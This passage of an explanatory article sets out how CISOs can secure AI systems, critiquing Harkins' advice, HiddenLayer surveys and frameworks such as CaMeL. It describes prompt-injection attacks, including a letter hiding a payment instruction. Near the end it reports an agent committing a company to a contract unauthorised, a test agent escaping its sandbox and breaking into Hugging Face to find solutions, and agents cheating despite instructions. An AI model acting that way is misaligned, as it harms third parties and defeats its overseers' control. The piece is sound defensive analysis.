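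Companies have too many add-ons to track without software. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, the security firm Noma found that a typical large company had well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents. Noma sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in a high count. Even with half as many, a spreadsheet updated once a quarter would soon be out of date.

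### Shadow AI and the case against bans

Shadow AI is AI that staff or business units use without the company's knowledge or approval, like the insurer's free chatbot. In 2026, HiddenLayer reported that 76 percent of organizations considered shadow AI a definite or probable problem, up from 61 percent in 2025.

HiddenLayer's earlier announcements don't support that comparison. The 61 percent figure appears in the release for the 2024 survey, while the release for the 2025 survey gives 72 percent. The rise since 2025 may be only 4 points, which could be due to chance in samples of 250. The wording also changed, from a "problem" in 2024 to a "major risk" in 2025, and HiddenLayer may have asked a second question in 2025 that produced 61 percent. Concern is clearly common, but these figures don't establish that it jumped in a year.

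These surveys measure how many managers see a problem, not how much unapproved AI their staff use. In the survey that Digital IT News described, 81 percent said they lacked full visibility into how and where their organizations used AI. The other 19 percent may be too confident, since nobody can count tools they haven't found. HiddenLayer's 2024 survey has the same problem. Its respondents reported an average of 1,689 models, yet 61 percent also acknowledged AI that the IT department didn't officially know about or control. A company that believes its list is complete should check it against network traffic or an anonymous staff survey.

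Harkins thinks companies created part of the problem of unapproved tools when they banned ChatGPT after its release. Staff get around a ban, which takes only a personal phone. The company then can't see what they share or learn which uses they find valuable. He accepts that a company sometimes has to block a tool, but wants blocks to be "tactical and temporary".

The strength of this argument depends on how many people a ban stops. Suppose 1,000 employees would use a public chatbot if they could, and after a ban 150 use it on their phones. The company can no longer see what those 150 are doing, but the other 850 have stopped sending the chatbot anything. In this example, the ban makes leaks worse only if hidden use is almost seven times as risky per person as open use. The ban may still prevent a lot of useful work. Harkins gave no figures for either effect. Where one leak could expose medical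 records, it seems reasonable to block public chatbots until staff have a safe alternative, and Harkins' exception allows for that.

### The roundabout

Harkins' alternative is the "roundabout theory", which they first applied to social media. Drivers slow down at a roundabout but keep moving. They burn less fuel, and their collisions usually do less damage. Harkins wants employees to approach public chatbots with the same care.

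When an employee opens a chatbot's website, a warning screen appears. On it, the company names the site, tells the employee not to disclose personal information or intellectual property, and says that it trusts them but will hold them accountable for mistakes. The employee confirms that they understand and continues to the site. The company then looks for violations. If it finds one, it can show that the employee had fair warning and take disciplinary action, including dismissal in serious cases.

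Harkins gave the example of a manager who wants help with a performance review. Without a warning, the manager might type in the employee's name and details of their behavior. After seeing the warning screen, the manager might ask for a paragraph on how to coach someone whose language can seem abrasive. The manager still gets help, and the chatbot's operator learns nothing about the employee.

Harkins said that simple steps like this could have removed "probably 95 percent of the risk", but offered no data. Preventing most leaks may also leave much of the risk in place, because some leaks are far more serious than others. If staff paste confidential material into a chatbot 200 times a month, and a warning prevents 190 of those cases, it has stopped 95 percent of them, but most of the risk may remain if one of the other ten contains the whole customer database. A company could test the idea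 by showing the warning screen to half its departments for three months and comparing how often, and how seriously, each half breaks the rules.

The comparison with traffic also has a weakness. A roundabout slows even inattentive drivers because the road bends, but an employee who sees the same screen every morning can click through it without reading.

The threat of discipline could also discourage staff from admitting which AI tools they already use, which the company needs to know for its inventory. The company would be sensible to promise not to punish anyone for past use they honestly report, and to enforce the rules only from the day the warnings start.

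### Approved tools

An approved tool can do more than a warning because the software enforces some of the limits. Harkins described one to Goodchild as a company interface to a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT. It could filter prompts, log who uses it, block uploads of sensitive files and set permissions by job. The insurer could let claims staff use medical details in the tool but prevent the marketing department from doing so.

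This is what Harkins means by telling CISOs to be "choice architects". The term, from behavioral economics, describes someone who arranges options so that people tend to choose well without being forced. So the approved tool has to be at least as convenient as the public one. If it's slower, runs an older model or refuses too many harmless requests, staff will go back to using the public one on their phones. The approved tool's logs will also collect confidential prompts in one place, so the tool and its logs need their own line in the inventory.

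Warnings and convenience influence agents much less than they influence people. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) describes agents that change records, create accounts and release code before any person reviews the action. No employee is there to read a warning. The company has to decide in advance which tools an approved agent can use and which actions must wait for a person's approval.

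## How the security chief should test controls and report to management

Harkins wants a CISO to establish what each AI system does for the business before looking at threats. HiddenLayer's 2024 letter to NIST called this first step a benefit assessment. After completing it for each system in the AI inventory, the CISO checks which existing controls would hinder an attacker, then reports to management. Harkins told ReversingLabs that security chiefs should explain "what controls do what and what they don't do", so that executives can judge whether the protection is enough for the value at stake.

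A CISO has reasons to understate gaps in this report, because admitting one can look like admitting failure, and to exaggerate them, because a long list helps to win a bigger budget. Management therefore needs to see how the CISO reached each judgment.

### The color-coded review

Harkins uses a spreadsheet to rate about 25 common security controls against the known attacks on AI. A control is red if it does nothing about an attack, yellow if it gives partial or indirect protection, and green if its makers designed it to manage that risk. According to ReversingLabs, Harkins sorted the attacks into three groups. Some target the model itself, by corrupting its training data, fooling it or stealing it. Others use malicious input, such as prompt injection. The rest come through the model files and software that a company downloads.

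Harkins found a lot of red, a little yellow and no green. One yellow example is the web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. Some vendors have extended their firewalls to look for prompt injection, and Harkins expects these to catch simple, common attempts and miss the rest.

The absence of green proves less than it seems. If green means that a tool was designed for attacks on AI, older tools can't be green, however much they help, and a new product could qualify even if it misses most attacks. The written account in ReversingLabs instead defines green as sufficient for the risk. That would make it a finding about performance, but Harkins described no tests behind the colors. A CISO who copies the method should write the date and result of the latest test next to each color.

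In *Traditional Cybersecurity Controls DO NOT STOP Attacks Against AI*, Harkins called firewalls, encryption and access controls essential despite the article's title, and credited access controls with keeping unauthorized people away from models. But he argued that these tools can't check whether training data is valid or detect inputs altered to fool a model. He recommended monitoring each model's inputs and outputs, and attacking the company's own models to see how they respond.

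### A grid for one claims model

The invented insurer's fraud detection model is a good test case. The claims department downloaded the model and retrained it on old claims, and only employees can log in to it.

| Attack | Login controls | Antivirus | Network monitoring | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code hidden in the model file | Red | Yellow: may stop known malware | Yellow: may notice data leaving | Scan the file before loading it |
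| False records added to the training data | Yellow: limit who can edit records | Red | Red | Test each new version on claims with known answers |
| A false claim written to look honest to the model | Red | Red | Red | Recheck a random sample of approved claims |
| An employee copies the model by querying it repeatedly | Yellow: identify the user | Red | Yellow: may notice unusual volume | Limit queries per user |

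The false claim is the hardest of these to deal with, because the attacker doesn't have to break in. The model is internal, but it reads the claims that customers send the insurer every day.

If fraudsters learn to get 500 false claims a year past the model, at $3,000 each, the insurer loses $1.5 million a year. If the model approves 60,000 claims a year and staff recheck 2 percent of them, they will look at 1,200 claims, about ten of which should be false. At $40 a check, this costs $48,000 a year. The checks would stop very little fraud directly, but ten similar cases should be enough for someone to notice a pattern.

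Insurers were rechecking claims long before they had AI, but a list of security products wouldn't include that control. So the CISO and the people who run the business process should fill in the grid together. The CISO can then briefly report to management that the model saves $6 million a year, that no current security tool would detect a claim written to fool it, and that spending $48,000 would give the insurer a fair chance of detecting one within months. The head of claims, who owns the model, can decide whether to pay.

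### Protecting internal models

The grid also strengthens Harkins' case for guarding valuable internal models as carefully as databases and factory systems. He added that an attacker doesn't need a data scientist's privileges. An ordinary user of a model may be able to steal it or extract data from it, so one claims handler's stolen password could be enough.

The comparison with databases doesn't show what kind of protection a model needs, though. Companies mostly protect a sensitive database with stricter versions of familiar controls, such as fewer people with access, stronger encryption and more detailed logs. So the insurer should tighten access to its fraud model before it buys anything new. Some models don't need tighter controls. A tool that sorts the cafeteria's suggestion box needs less protection than a model that stops $6 million of fraud, provided the tool can't reach anything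 sensitive.

### When a company sees no attacks

Many security leaders have told Harkins that they give AI threats a low priority because they rarely see any. Harkins answers, as with Cylance, that a company without monitoring built for AI models wouldn't know if it were under attack. In the interview with ReversingLabs, Harkins compared this to the period ten or fifteen years ago when intruders could stay in a company's network for hundreds of days because the tools for finding them were poor.

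Suppose a company estimates a 20 percent chance that someone attacked its models last year. If its tools would catch only one attack in ten, a year without alerts should lower that estimate to about 18 percent. If they would catch nine in ten, the estimate should fall to about 2 percent. So a year without alerts is weak evidence of safety unless monitoring is good, but it isn't evidence of an attack either.

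The same goes for the 31 percent of organizations in HiddenLayer's 2026 survey that didn't know whether they had suffered an AI breach. (The press release calls this "over a third", but 31 percent is slightly less.) The figure measures what respondents knew. Some of their companies may have had a breach and others not, and an IT leader may not have heard about an incident that another team handled. Adding these companies to the ones that reported breaches would be a mistake.

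Harkins' answer could also justify monitoring for every threat that nobody has seen, which no company can afford. The benefit assessment helps limit what to monitor. A company could monitor its two or three most valuable models for six months, with staged attacks to check that the monitoring works, and then decide whether to extend it.

### Paying for controls

Harkins wants CISOs to find out when executives are considering an AI project and ask for a share of its budget. In an example from ReversingLabs, a company gives an AI initiative $25 million, and Harkins argues that at least some of that should go to managing cyber risk. He didn't suggest a percentage, but 2 percent would give the security team $500,000 and 5 percent would give it $1.25 million.

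It makes sense to settle the funding at this stage, because a project's sponsors can still change its design and expected return. But a project's cost, like its revenue, is a poor guide to its risk, and a one-time share of that cost won't pay for years of monitoring. The CISO would do better to estimate the cost of closing the gaps in the grid and include it, along with the yearly costs, in the project's business case.

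In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 91 percent of organizations had added AI security budgets for 2025, but more than 40 percent allocated less than 10 percent of their budget to AI security. HiddenLayer presents this as a shortfall, and it may be one, but nobody has established the right share. A company with little AI shouldn't spend a tenth of its security budget on protecting it.

### Using existing security programs

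Some of Harkins' advice takes little extra work because it adds AI to what security teams already do. Many large companies have a threat intelligence program, which collects information about attackers and their methods. Harkins would add sources that cover attacks on AI. Security teams also have plans for responding to incidents, and the HiddenLayer letter recommends that companies have one for AI and regularly test and update it.

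An ordinary incident plan may not cover everything that comes up in an AI incident. If the insurer suspects that someone has corrupted its fraud model, it needs to know who can switch the model off, how staff will assess claims in the meantime, which earlier version they can trust, and how many past decisions they have to review. Reinstalling the model won't help if the false records are still in its training data.

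Harkins would ask the same questions about the security team's own products, since many of them contain AI and have deep access to the company's systems. He thought that the companies hit hardest by a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024 had not planned for such a failure.

### Responsible AI policies and security

"It's not responsible if it's not secure," Harkins told Goodchild. Many companies have responsible AI policies that cover fairness, transparency, accountability and bias, mostly while a model is in development. Harkins argued that companies can't keep these promises if an attacker can change how the model behaves once it is in use. For example, Harkins said one technique could bypass the built-in safety rules of every major language model at the time.

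The slogan is right that a responsible AI policy needs security behind it. A bank that tested its lending model for bias can't vouch for the results after someone has tampered with the model. But a secure model can still make unfair decisions about applicants, so a CISO shouldn't present security as a replacement for the rest of the policy. Some checks can help with both fairness and security. If the bank compares its model's decisions from month to month, it may notice either unfair treatment or tampering.

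Harkins was due to take up this theme at the CSO Cybersecurity Awards & Conference on May 12, 2026, in a 15-minute talk titled "When Trust has No Security, AI Risks Everything". According to Foundry's agenda, the talk would challenge the assumption that a compliant, well-built AI system is secure. Harkins was also listed for sessions on planning for fast-changing risks and on how AI will reshape attack and defense. The agenda gives only titles and summaries, so it shows the planned topics but not what Harkins said on stage.

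### What MLDR and CaMeL stand for

The interview with Goodchild recommends two frameworks and gives the wrong name for both. It expands MLDR as "Model Lifecycle Defense and Response" and describes a set of practices that runs from training to maintenance. In the 2024 letter, which Harkins signed, HiddenLayer used MLDR for Machine Learning Detection and Response, the name of its early runtime product. A reader might think Harkins was recommending a general method, when the name belongs to a product HiddenLayer sells.

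CaMeL is a Google DeepMind design whose name stands for Capabilities for Machine Learning, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which presents an extension to it. CaMeL protects agents from prompt injection by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. The interview also wrongly expands the name as "Content and Memory Layering", which supposedly separates what a model knows from what someone asks it to do.

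CaMeL uses two language models. One writes a plan for the user's request as a short program, without reading outside material such as emails and documents. The other reads that material but can't use any tools and can only return pieces of information. The software labels each piece with its source and who may read it, then checks those labels against the company's rules before each use of a tool.

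Suppose the insurer's claims agent receives a letter with a hidden instruction to send the payment to a criminal's account. The model that reads the letter can't order a payment, but it might still return the criminal's account number as the customer's, so separating the two models isn't enough. The labels address this by letting a rule block payments to any account number that came from a letter.

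CaMeL checks one action at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole task, such as requiring an agent to close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks the full plan before the agent starts.

Harkins' underlying advice is sound, even though the names Harkins used were wrong. Harkins warned against putting sensitive data and the instructions for using it in the same prompt, because this gives away both access and control. CaMeL separates data and instructions more rigorously, using ideas about permissions and information flow that computer scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

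### New controls or extended ones

Other security specialists think companies can protect AI mostly by extending their existing controls. Brockway (2026), in *Inheriting the Receipts*, argues that companies need no new doctrine, team or budget line for AI. They already manage identities, stop sensitive data from leaving, check their code, monitor their systems and respond to incidents. Brockway would apply these practices to AI and sees speed as the only new problem, since agents act faster than people can review their actions.

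Brockway then asks for several controls that many companies don't have. Every action by an agent should carry the identity of the person who delegated it, all AI traffic should pass through a gateway that enforces policy, and agents' access should expire with each task. Brockway also wants alerts for attempts to break a model's safety rules. "No new budget line" seems optimistic, because companies without these controls would have to buy or build them, even if they may extend old principles.

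OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for CISOs, takes a similar approach. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and only the access that its current task requires. It also recommends treating everything an agent reads as untrusted and enforcing limits close to the system they protect. For example, the payment system itself would refuse a payment above the limit. Like HiddenLayer, which benefits if companies feel exposed, OpenAI has a commercial interest, because it sells agents and benefits if companies feel able to adopt them.

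In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the related argument that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, like employees with access to important systems (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He wants them to limit each model's privileges, log its actions and keep these controls outside the model, so that a compromised model can't switch them off. He also wants an authorized person to always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

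In *Reflections on RSAC 2026* (2026), a post about a large security conference, HiddenLayer agrees that extended controls help "at certain layers" but insists that AI also needs purpose-built ones. It complains that many vendors have relabeled old products as AI security, and advises buyers to ask for evidence that a product works against real attacks. That is good advice, and buyers should apply it to HiddenLayer too, since the post contains no test results.

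Much of this disagreement disappears once a company asks what each system can do. The insurer's claims agent can pay people, so limits on its access and daily payments reduce the damage if someone fools it. The fraud model can only give an answer, so it can approve a false claim without exceeding its permissions, and tightening them wouldn't help. The attack on Cylance's antivirus model also worked by getting a wrong answer from the model, which may be why Harkins puts so much weight on protecting the model itself. A company should probably start securing its agents by extending its access controls to them. It also needs to test models that classify or score and check their answers, with or without a specialized product.

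### Harm without an attacker

All the threats in Harkins' color-coded review involve an attacker, but an agent can do harm without one. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but nobody authorized it to commit the company to a contract. A tool that looks for hostile input would miss this because none of the input is hostile. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent to its assigned task and require separate approval for any new commitment.

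*You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* (Cheah, 2026) describes a more serious case. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for solutions to the test there. No person directed the attack. Cheah recommends that companies add AI agents to their lists of possible adversaries and consider what their own agents might do to others.

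For Hugging Face, this was still an intrusion, and defenses against human attackers remained relevant. Harkins' approach fits Hugging Face's position reasonably well, but is less suited to the company running the agent, which has to restrain a system that nobody has compromised. Telling the agent to behave may not be enough. Cheah cites 2025 research by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which instructions not to cheat on a task had a negligible effect.

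Harkins partly addresses the problem. The design goal of no material event applies whatever the cause, and the HiddenLayer letter asks companies to check that their AI behaves predictably. But a CISO who uses the color-coded review for agents should add rows for mistakes, such as an agent that exceeds its task, deletes the wrong records or repeats an action thousands of times. The CISO should also add a row for the emergency brake, and the company should test it. As OpenAI points out, stopping an agent may not cancel access it has already passed to another service, so staff need to be able to do both.

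### How far the CISO's job has changed

Security teams have taken on much of the responsibility that Harkins wants them to have. Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) summarizes a survey of 536 practitioners and 57 CISOs by SANS, a security training organization. The survey found that 76 percent of security teams had a role in governing AI, up from 68 percent a year earlier. But only 36 percent had a formal program for AI risk, only 16 percent monitored continuously, and 63 percent said they couldn't see where AI was running or what it could reach. Backslash sells tools for finding AI and sponsored the survey, but it didn't write the survey report.

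Half of the leaders in the survey said their organization had a formal program, compared with 36 percent of practitioners. The survey included only 57 CISOs, so chance could explain much of that gap. The gap might also mean that some programs exist mainly on paper, which is Harkins's complaint about AI committees.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Deloitte, which advises companies on cyber risk, surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue. Forty-nine percent said their organization had a CISO, up from 31 percent in 2023. Some of the other organizations may give the work to someone with a different title, but many large companies apparently have no executive with the job Harkins describes.

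Deloitte sees the CISO as a coordinator who makes sure that each important use of AI has a business owner, a technical owner and someone to oversee the risk. This role carries less responsibility for the outcome than the one Harkins proposes, in which the CISO shares it equally with the other executives. Deloitte also suggests figures that a CISO could report to management alongside the color-coded grid, including the share of agents with a named owner, the time it takes to revoke an agent's access and the number of unresolved policy exceptions.
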